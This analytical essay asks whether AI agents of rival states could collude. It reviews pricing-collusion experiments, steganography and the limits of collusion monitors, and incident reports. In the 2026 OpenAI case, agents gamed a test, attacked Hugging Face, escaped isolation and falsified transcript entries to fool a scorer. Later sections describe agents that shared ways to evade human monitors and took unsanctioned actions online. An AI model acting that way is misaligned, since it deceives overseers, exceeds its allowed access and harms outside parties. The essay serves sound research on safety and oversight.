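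Researchers can use a forced-deviation test to distinguish high prices that programs charge by mistake from those sustained by the threat of retaliation. They let the programs settle, make one cut its price for a single round, then return control to it and observe how its competitor responds. There is no particular reason to expect a competitor that was overcharging by mistake to react to the cut, but if the high price depends on retaliation, the competitor should respond strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable.

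In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the competitor responded to a forced price cut by lowering its own price in the following round. In most cases, both programs were back at their old prices within five to seven rounds. The program forced to cut ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent of its long-run profit. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices even further in the next round before raising them again, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to a resting point.

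The researchers also removed the conditions that make retaliation work. Without memory, the programs earned little more than the competitive profit. When d was 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the profit gain was only 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could have come from the coarse list of available prices. These results are strong evidence of reciprocity, at least for Q-learning. The punishment was also milder than the permanent price war in the port calculation. The programs sometimes cut prices to experiment, which would eventually have set off such a war, so they learned to return to cooperation after punishing a cut.

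### Language models skip the training

Language models already have a general knowledge of markets and need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy could see the last 100 rounds and leave notes for itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or say that its competitor was a computer program.

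They ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. The versions differed only in a few lines. One repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both produced prices and profits above the competitive level, but the first version led to much higher prices than the second, sometimes higher than a cartel would charge, and to profits close to a cartel's. Agents given the first version also answered, when asked, that lower prices typically sell more, so the reminder seems to have changed what the agents focused on rather than what they knew.

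Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference at a lower level. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first version and 29 percent with the second. Fish and colleagues also report that their results hold for GPT-5.2, a much later model than GPT-4, so the effect isn't limited to one old model.

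It is less clear how much of this is reciprocity. Fish and colleagues measured how each agent's price followed its competitor's previous price. When the competitor had charged 10 cents less, agents with the first version charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and agents with the second version about a fifth of a cent less. The effect lasted several rounds but was much weaker than the punishment in the Q-learning experiment. The researchers measured it in ordinary play, without forcing any agent to cut its price.

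The researchers had stronger evidence that worry about retaliation affected the agents' prices. They restarted finished runs from an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5 percent of the markup that a cartel would charge, while notes about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. These agents acted on their notes, but an overseer could not necessarily rely on such text to reveal collusion.

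Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight of its own agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

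The second result is closer to the port case but hard to interpret. Anthropic gives no profit figures for the game and describes no forced price cut. The same publication also gives examples of copies of one model behaving alike. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered their scores. The matching prices could therefore be correlated behaviour rather than tacit cooperation. A partner-swap test with a different model would help to settle which it is.

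### Sellers that run different software

Real competitors often use different programs, and some use none. The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). According to Lee's summary, margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software just found better prices, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. This suggests that margins rose because of how the two programs responded to each other. But the petrol data cannot show how margins stayed high, because nobody could make one station cut its price to see how the other responded, and firms rarely reveal what their software does.

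Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested differences between sellers one at a time, using agents that ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit reached prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had poorer access to its competitor's past prices. When an agent competed against a Q-learning program, the figure was 2 percent if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent if it was still adapting.

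A difference in size between the models had almost no effect. When a model with 32 billion weights competed with one with 14 billion, prices settled 21 percent above the competitive level. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding more sellers eventually weakened cooperation, though not steadily. Prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

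Lee tested models from different companies in the four-seller market, using the cheapest version of each company's model with reasoning off or at the minimum. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 rounds and averaged the last 50 rounds. In markets with two models, each model ran two of the four sellers. The last column counts runs in which prices had almost stopped changing.

| Sellers' models | Profit gain | Average of the models' own markets | Settled runs (of 20) |
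|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

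Mixing models did not reliably prevent high profits. The three pairings of an American model with a Chinese one had profit gains from −0.11 to 0.73, so the models' nationality alone would predict very little. Markets with Gemini tended to be more profitable because it opened with the highest price and stopped cutting its price while prices were still high. The differences between individual pairs could be due to chance, since none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. There is stronger evidence that profits fell when all four models competed together.

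Retaliation did little to keep prices high in Lee's experiment. They stayed high largely because the agents had stopped adjusting them. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents that were newly undercut by a competitor lowered their own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents did so 18 percent of the time. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this and earned more by charging 1.79 on average while the Gemini agents stayed at 1.85. These undercuts occurred in ordinary play, but the weak response suggests that the high prices would do badly in a forced-deviation test.

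In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, all the sellers kept the price of 3.00 that they had posted in the first round. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet they described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Every Gemini agent in the experiment had opened at 3.00. These runs are a clear case of correlated behaviour and poor learning, because the agents shared an opening price and then failed to correct it.

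*Institutional AI* (2026) tested small models from three American companies in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. It built on a 2024 experiment in which language-model agents divided up the products between them without exchanging messages. According to Lee's summary, pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Forbidding collusion in an agent's instructions can help with some models, but a government would have to test whether it works with its own. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. In *Institutional AI*, however, outside enforcement reduced collusion and a written ban did not. Garra found that a warning lowered prices without removing the problem, while charging the agents for the expected damage brought prices close to the competitive level.

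Coordination can also arise when only one side is sophisticated. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From the third round, the model matched the rule's price. They split the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed. The researchers present this as an illustration from one run, but it suggests how an advanced agent might reach a truce with a basic script that stops attacking when it isn't attacked.

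### From markets to rival states

The evidence applies most directly to state-owned traders, because they too set prices, watch the market and try to make money. For cyber agents, it supports the more general point that agents can cooperate tacitly without any goals beyond those their principals assigned. But high prices usually served the assigned goal in these experiments, and the experiments do not show agents helping a competitor at their own principal's expense.

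Sellers in these markets also meet the same competitors hundreds of times. In Lee's experiment, Claude agents facing only each other settled on a price within 10 to 15 rounds. Two agents in the port could exchange that many moves in minutes, so cyber operations are closest to the pricing experiments in the number of interactions. Drones that pass each other a few times a year would have far less opportunity to coordinate. Q-learning programs would also have to learn separately, because neither government could train its program against the other's real one. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs' strategies varied between sessions, depending on how the two had interacted. Programs that had learned separately might therefore not recognise each other's restraint or punishment.

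Sellers also see each other's prices exactly and immediately. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the profit gain fell only from 0.85 to 0.70, but the programs could still see every price. Hiding the competitor's moves weakens coordination much more. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment with two language-model agents, hiding the competitor's price cut the price increase roughly in half, and replacing the detailed history with a summary had a similar effect. Combining both changes with less frequent decisions left prices only about an eighth of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level.

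An agent in a contested network often has poor information about its competitor. This need not rule out cooperation entirely, since the agent can sometimes infer its competitor's restraint from its own results. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, an agent that could not see its competitor's price still sold enough at high prices to keep raising its own. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with a competitive level of about 0.13 and a maximum of 0.36. A port agent might similarly infer a truce if its tools are still in place the next morning.

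The sellers' shared interest in high prices is a bigger difference. They compete over how to divide the profit, but all of them can earn more at the customers' expense. Rival states may both gain from less fighting in the port, but what one state gains from reading the other's secret files is largely the other's loss. The agents in the experiments were also told to seek profit and were not told to defeat anyone. Since a reminder about underselling was enough to change prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment, an order that names an enemy could plausibly make restraint much less likely. Experiments that give agents directly conflicting tasks are a better guide to how agents would act under such an order.

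Finally, a seller can recover from being undercut. In Lee's market, the undercut seller's profit falls from 0.20 to 0.08 for one round, and it can cut its own price in the next. No seller in the standard game can put its competitor out of business, so the game cannot show whether a language model would hold back from a decisive first strike.

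## Could rival systems exchange hidden messages?

Pricing programs can respond only to each other's prices, but many agents working for rival states would see each other's text or files. They could use steganography to hide messages in them. One hidden message could settle a question that agents might need many rounds of tacit cooperation to work out, such as which servers a truce covers.

Researchers usually explain steganography with a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter and will separate them at the first sign of a secret message. Ordinary encryption would give them away because the warden would see gibberish, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look ordinary.

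The idea of a hidden channel began as a way to cheat in systems for verifying arms control treaties, as Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the United States planned to shuttle 100 missiles among 1,000 launch sites so that the Soviet Union would never know which sites to attack. A sealed device at each site would report whether it held a missile, and the Soviet Union would supply the part that proved each report genuine. Simmons, who worked at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, noticed that this part could hide extra information in the reports and reveal the missiles' locations. Identifying one site out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons put down to its cost. This account rests on what Simmons wrote about 20 years later, and a reader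 who knew the missiles doubted parts of it.

### How many messages a watcher needs

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Let P(x) be the probability of a message x when the sender is hiding nothing, and Q(x) its probability when the sender is hiding something. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two distributions are:

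D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum covers every possible message. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if D(P‖Q) is at most ε. If ε is 0, the two distributions are identical and the warden can only guess.

If the warden sees n independent messages and tolerates a fixed rate of false alarms, the best possible test misses the hidden traffic with a probability that falls roughly as 2^(−nε). The warden needs about 6.64/ε messages to get that probability down to 1 percent.

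Suppose that half of an agent's ordinary log entries are longer than twenty words, and that the share rises to 60 percent when the agent is hiding something. If length is the only difference, then

D = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits,

and the watcher needs about 226 entries. If the share rises only to 51 percent, D drops to about 0.00029 bits and the watcher needs about 23,000. A difference one tenth as large therefore takes about a hundred times as many entries to detect. The formula is too optimistic for a watcher who also wants false alarms in no more than 1 percent of clean cases. That takes about 530 entries in the first case and 54,000 in the second.

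A busy agent in the port might write 54,000 entries in a few days, but the calculation also assumes that the watcher knows exactly what ordinary entries look like. Cachin warns that the theory is only as good as its model of ordinary messages. A string of random characters counts as perfectly hidden if ordinary messages are random too, but no real warden would let prisoners send one. In a contested network, an agent's ordinary writing changes with the fighting, so a shift from 50 to 51 percent could just reflect a new intruder. The agents may also need to say very little. "Shall we stop?" needs only a one-bit answer, and they could settle it long before the watcher had enough entries to notice.

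### Agreeing on a code

In Cachin's model, the watcher knows everything about the method except a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The Soviet Union could easily have arranged such a key, since it would have built the device and received the reports. Two agents built by opposing states have had no opportunity to arrange one.

Von Ahn and Hopper point out in *Public-Key Steganography* that secure steganography is impossible in models like Cachin's without a shared secret, because any procedure that would reveal the message to the receiver would also reveal it to the watcher. They prove that public-key cryptography can hide messages without a shared secret, as long as the watcher cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems. The receiver publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. But the sender still has to know the public key, and using such keys may itself raise suspicion,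 since an agent assigned to guard cargo records, for example, has no obvious reason to publish one.

Two agents derived from the same open-weight model might independently choose the same code for hidden messages. But either government could run that model and prompt it to choose a code, so the code would not be secret. A convention published on the open web would not be secret either. Such codes could still work until somebody thought to check for them.

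Experiments with language models also suggest that agreeing on a hidden scheme is harder than hiding information. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could hide information in natural-sounding text. Mathew and colleagues found in the same year that badly chosen training rewards can produce simple hidden signalling without anyone asking for it. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main barrier is now agreeing on a common scheme, because models planning separately often chose the same broad type but never matched on every detail of an undetectable one.

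Rippin and colleagues used only Anthropic models and told them to find a scheme that a partner could use. Agents from rival countries' developers, without that instruction, would presumably match even less often. But the researchers collected only 100 plans per model in each setting, so they could easily have missed a rare match. Their models also had one attempt each, while agents in the port might meet for weeks.

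A hidden message in the port would not prove that the two agents were conspiring. One government might have ordered its agent to spy by sending secret reports home from inside the network, as the Soviet device could have done. The other side's agent might have had no part in it.

### Detecting collusion from outside

A government that suspects its agent of secretly dealing with a rival's agent cannot inspect the rival's model. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that doesn't require access to the models or their private instructions. Agents from different organisations share a platform, and the monitor sees some or all of their messages, commands and timing. The detector combines five kinds of statistical evidence into a single score without trying to decode anything. Each kind would run into difficulties when applied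 to rival governments' agents.

| Evidence | What the detector checks | Difficulty in the port |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Whether an agent's messages help to predict outcomes they should have no bearing on | Opponents react to each other anyway |
| Shuffled identities | Whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than after a random shuffle of the agents' names | There are only two agents, with different orders |
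| Wording | Whether word patterns differ from those in ordinary messages | The government has no sample of the rival's agent that it knows to be clean |
| Timing | Whether the gaps between actions form an unusual pattern | Fighting and software faults also change the timing |
| Commands | Whether the order and content of commands are unusual | Attack and defence both involve unusual commands |

The main signal is mutual information, which is zero when what an agent wrote doesn't help predict the outcome. In an auction, for instance, the phrasing of one firm's bid should not help predict which of its competitors will win. The port has no equally clear rule, because each agent is supposed to read the other's traces and act on them.

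Ghanem sets the detector's alarm threshold using scores from sessions known to be free of collusion, so that either 1 percent or 0.1 percent of those sessions would exceed it. Even the stricter setting could produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 involves collusion and that the detector catches every case. At the 1 percent setting, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real case, so only about one alarm in 101 would be real. At the 0.1 percent setting, about one in 11 would be real. A government that shut down its agent after every alarm would usually be shutting down a defender that had not colluded.

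Rival governments would also struggle to set the threshold. Each could record its own agent practising against an imitation of the rival's agent, but it could not be sure that the real one behaves the same way. The false-alarm rate measured in these practice sessions might therefore be wrong in the port.

Ghanem plans to test the detector in simulated auctions, peer review and software review, with 4 to 16 agents. The colluding agents would know how the detector works and keep changing their secret code in response, which is a much harder test than catching one fixed code. The design is promising, but Ghanem has not yet measured any detection rates, and the figures in the paper's results are placeholders that show what such results might look like.

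The paper's mathematical limit does not depend on those tests. If a detector raises false alarms at a rate α, the share of colluding cases it catches is at most

α + √(ε/2),

where ε is the relative entropy again, now measured with natural logarithms. This limit applies to every detector that sees the same evidence, however sophisticated it is. In Ghanem's example, ε is 0.005 for each decision the monitor makes. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, no detector could then catch more than 6 percent of cases.

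More evidence raises the limit. If the monitor pooled 100 independent sets of evidence like this, the total ε would be 0.5 and the limit would rise to 51 percent. If it saw only a quarter of the colluding agents' messages, the limit would fall back to 26 percent. A real detector could do far worse than these limits. For a government in the port, long records are therefore valuable, and a week without suspicious findings is weak evidence that an agent sending almost nothing isn't colluding.

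A government can also limit hidden messages without having to detect them. Ghanem notes that interfaces that accept only fixed formats leave less room to hide a message. This would suit a cyber agent that sends short status codes, but not an agent negotiating a treaty, which has to write freely.

### Looking inside the models

Rose and colleagues tried a method that needs much more access. To detect collusion, they used probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity while it runs. They trained the probes on simulated committees in which some agents were told to collude, then tested them on a blackjack game in which agents passed each other hidden signals about the cards.

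The best probe-based method for each of four open-weight models scored 0.99 to 1.00 on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a colluding run a higher score than an honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. Language models that read only the transcripts could not tell the two kinds of run apart unless they first saw examples. Even after seeing some of the examples used to train the probes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

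Even when probes have a high AUROC, someone must still choose the score that triggers an alarm. Rose and colleagues mention a later study by Das and colleagues, in which the probes still ranked most runs correctly after the colluding agents learned that someone was monitoring them. But with a fixed threshold, the share of collusion the probes caught could fall sharply.

The probes also did less well when collusion arose without instructions, the kind that would matter most between rival states. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. Probes trained on instructed collusion worked only partly in these settings. The method also combines readings from several agents, while a government in the port could read only its own agent's activity. It might study an open-weight model related to the rival's, but that would not show what the rival's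 agent was doing in the network.

### Coordination with nothing to decode

Agents can collude through text without a code. As Ghanem acknowledges, they can coordinate with true statements that anyone can read, and a detector built to find hidden messages may miss this.

Monitors can also reach different conclusions from agents' conversations than from their actions. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared task and compared what the agents said with how much their actions hurt the joint result. Some agents wrote plans to collude but then often acted normally, while other collusion appeared only in the agents' actions. A government could similarly check whether its agent achieves less against the rival than it should. This would be harder than in the experiments because rival agents have no joint task to measure against.

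AI systems can cooperate tacitly without producing any suspicious text. The pricing programs that punished undercutting exchanged no messages, so even a perfect message detector would have found nothing. It would also miss two port agents that kept a truce this way.

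## Have AI agents already coordinated without permission?

AI agents have already coordinated without permission on a large scale, although nobody has documented a case between agents on opposing sides. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, even though the company had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, independent groups that study AI risks, published their own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs events from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning traces.

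### How the agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, each with its own task and closed-off workspace. But they all got software from the same internal store, where an agent could leave text for others to find. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

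The agents wrote in a compressed English that a person could have followed, at least roughly, so the incident is not evidence of steganography. They gave themselves names, shared files and divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents posted HOLD to make others leave a shared tool alone and VETO to block a plan, with mixed success. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, saw no reply and went ahead.

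Some of the agents' similar behaviour was only correlated. For example, two of them apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. But the agents also changed their plans in response to each other's messages, which was unauthorised coordination. It was also collusion, because it harmed both their principal and an outside company.

The attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat on the test. Early on 11 July, one agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server and another reproduced the result. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process its users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next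 day.

### Why they cooperated

Most of the agents that used the board were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks in OpenAI's own evaluations, and the test's creators think 30 to 40 percent are impossible to solve in the intended way. Those 198 tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to take part.

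Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this scorer, but OpenAI ran no such check.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had more than one motive.

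| Motive in the reasoning trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or log-ins | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning favours | 21 |

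The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the main result is plausible because a way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly every agent on the board. Helping peers seems to have been a secondary reason for joining the attack. That motive was more prominent in the board's daily work, where agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks and passed on their notes when they were running out of time.

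The threat of retaliation, which could sustain a truce in the port, explains little of this. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades of favours, and they noticed no agents using the others' work without contributing. Some agents helped even when they could expect nothing in return. An agent's run ended soon after it submitted its answer, yet several left scripts that would send the others information about the scorer after their own runs ended. In the theory of repeated games, cooperation should fail in a known last round.

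Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The board's organisers looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to try experiments that could crash their workspace or destroy the software they had to break into. One volunteer's run ended for good right after its experiment, and the others warned each other not to repeat it. Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer too early, so they believed they had little to lose. One that still had plenty of time left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own script just before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

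### Who joined and who refused

Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 percent took part, some only briefly. That figure covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, and those that did had usually found it while looking for a way to cheat. The figure therefore measures how readily agents that were already breaking the rules went on to do something worse, and a typical agent might well have behaved better.

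Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent complied. But no agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

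In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified entries so that the record misstated the command it ran or the result it got. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents falsified entries to deceive the automated scorer and seldom reasoned about deceiving people, but the same technique could mislead any government that relies on its agent's logs.

The investigation had important limits. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, within dates OpenAI had set, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators say they flagged any important removals. They had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, which was far too much for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule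 out that it had misled them. They also could not question the other model, an internal research system that ran about 95 percent of the agents. There is no doubt that the board existed and the attack happened, because the messages survive and Hugging Face found the intrusion independently. It is less certain what the agents' motives were and that there was no subtler deception.

### Other cases from the same summer

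The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, described a similar case in September. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. Other counts are somewhat lower, and one agent could have used several names. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), they also exchanged tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, whereas the Hugging Face agents rarely thought about hiding theirs.

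The agents' own statements would be weak evidence of where they came from, but OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Days later, the same researchers identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions, in some cases to communicate with each other, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

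Anthropic's models have done something similar on a smaller scale. In late July, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with models from several developers. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own account so that agents in other runs could use it, and later left written instructions on how they should coordinate. AISI's totals cover every kind of unsanctioned action, so they don't show how common coordination was. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage in which AISI was also unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

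Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that improvised channels could help AI systems develop misaligned goals (Clark 2026, in his newsletter *Import AI 472*). The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently had not developed such goals, since they broke into its systems to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

### Did training teach them to do it?

OpenAI suspects that the agents' habit of working together came from their training. It trains its leading models to divide large jobs among subagents, which each do part of the work and report back through an official tool. It had also trained the internal model in the Hugging Face attack to persist and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI believes that its models carried this behavior over to situations where nobody had provided the tool or asked them to collaborate.

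The records from training fit this explanation. In May, an agent missing a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it, and agents that found such notes began writing their own. In rare cases, training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. However, the explanation was proposed after the event. Training a similar model without the collaboration tasks, to see whether it still builds message boards, would be a better test, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

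Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the behaviour would be less worrying if it came mostly from subagent training, which a developer could change fairly easily. Anderson would find it more worrying if models were learning that recruiting others is a good way to reach almost any goal. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, and that confirming this would help to show how easily different kinds of training produce the behaviour.

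Anderson also argues more generally that agents that seem safe individually may be unsafe as a group. On the board, each agent that joined the attack gave the next one a reason to join, and the agents could use break-in methods they might not have found alone. Anderson admits that the strength of the peer influence is unclear, since the agents were already inclined to cheat.

The test conditions were unusual too. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anderson notes that these included monitoring systems. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure by more than 99 percent. If that result holds up, the models could be far less likely to do this in ordinary use. A military cyber agent would be closer to the test conditions, because a model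 that refuses to break into computers is useless for attack.

### How far this carries over to rival states

The agents on OpenAI's board ran on two models from the same developer. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own, perhaps because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. Agents from American and Chinese developers would have less in common, which makes coordination between them less likely. Coordination would be more likely if both governments had adapted the same open-weight model.

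The agents also had the same aim, and one agent's passing score didn't hurt the others. In the port, each agent has orders to remove the other, which is probably the strongest reason to expect less cooperation there. But agents with opposed orders can still share an interest in looking successful. For example, each could plant tools that the other can easily remove. An impossible order, such as keeping the network completely free of intruders, might push them towards such a scheme, much as impossible tasks pushed the ExploitGym agents towards cheating. The incidents show agents working together to fool the system they thought was grading them, but they don't show agents on opposing sides of a conflict doing this.

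The two agents at the port already meet one condition for coordinating, a shared channel, because both can write to the same disks. OpenAI's agents needed only a place where others would look, and they kept finding one. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it replaced the software store on 6 July, but agents had set up new ones by 8 July. The wiki shows that a public website can serve the same purpose, including for rival agents with internet access. However, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, any of which could have started a board, while the port has only two. Drones and crisis advisers without a common place to write would have even less opportunity.

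Active monitoring should make coordination less likely, and a government would presumably watch a military agent more closely than OpenAI watched its tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI was judging its own system with hindsight, and these agents were very open in their reasoning. Alerts also help only if people understand them. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the earlier message board, and they let the test continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. A rival government might keep such a break-in secret, leaving the government whose agent was responsible without that outside warning.

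Finally, the agents on OpenAI's board had little reason to lie to each other. They began signing messages cryptographically only on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. Even then, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An agent in the port has good reason to suspect that an offer from the other side is a trap, so a truce would be harder to reach. Rivalry also creates a danger that OpenAI's agents did not face. If an agent had learned in training to accept other agents' requests as readily as OpenAI's agents did, a rival government could tell its own agent to pose as a colleague and ask the first agent to stand down.

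## Do AI models given opposing goals cooperate or fight?

In experiments, AI models with opposing goals usually begin by fighting. Some newer models then make peace, often openly. In other tests, models have broken their instructions to protect another model. None of these experiments matches the port, where the agents serve rival governments, may be built by developers in different countries, and meet for weeks.

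### Nuclear crises with one winner

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six matches against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

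In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the model whose choice was replaced was told.

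Under the rules, the side that chose the more violent action took territory from the other, roughly in proportion to how much more violent its action was. A large enough lead won the match. If both sides chose the same level of violence, neither gained much ground, although heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models (of 12) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
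| Used tactical nuclear weapons (of 14) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further (of 14) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (of 14) | 0 | 1 | 2, both through accidents |
| Actions that matched the announcement | Over 70% | 50% | Over 70% |

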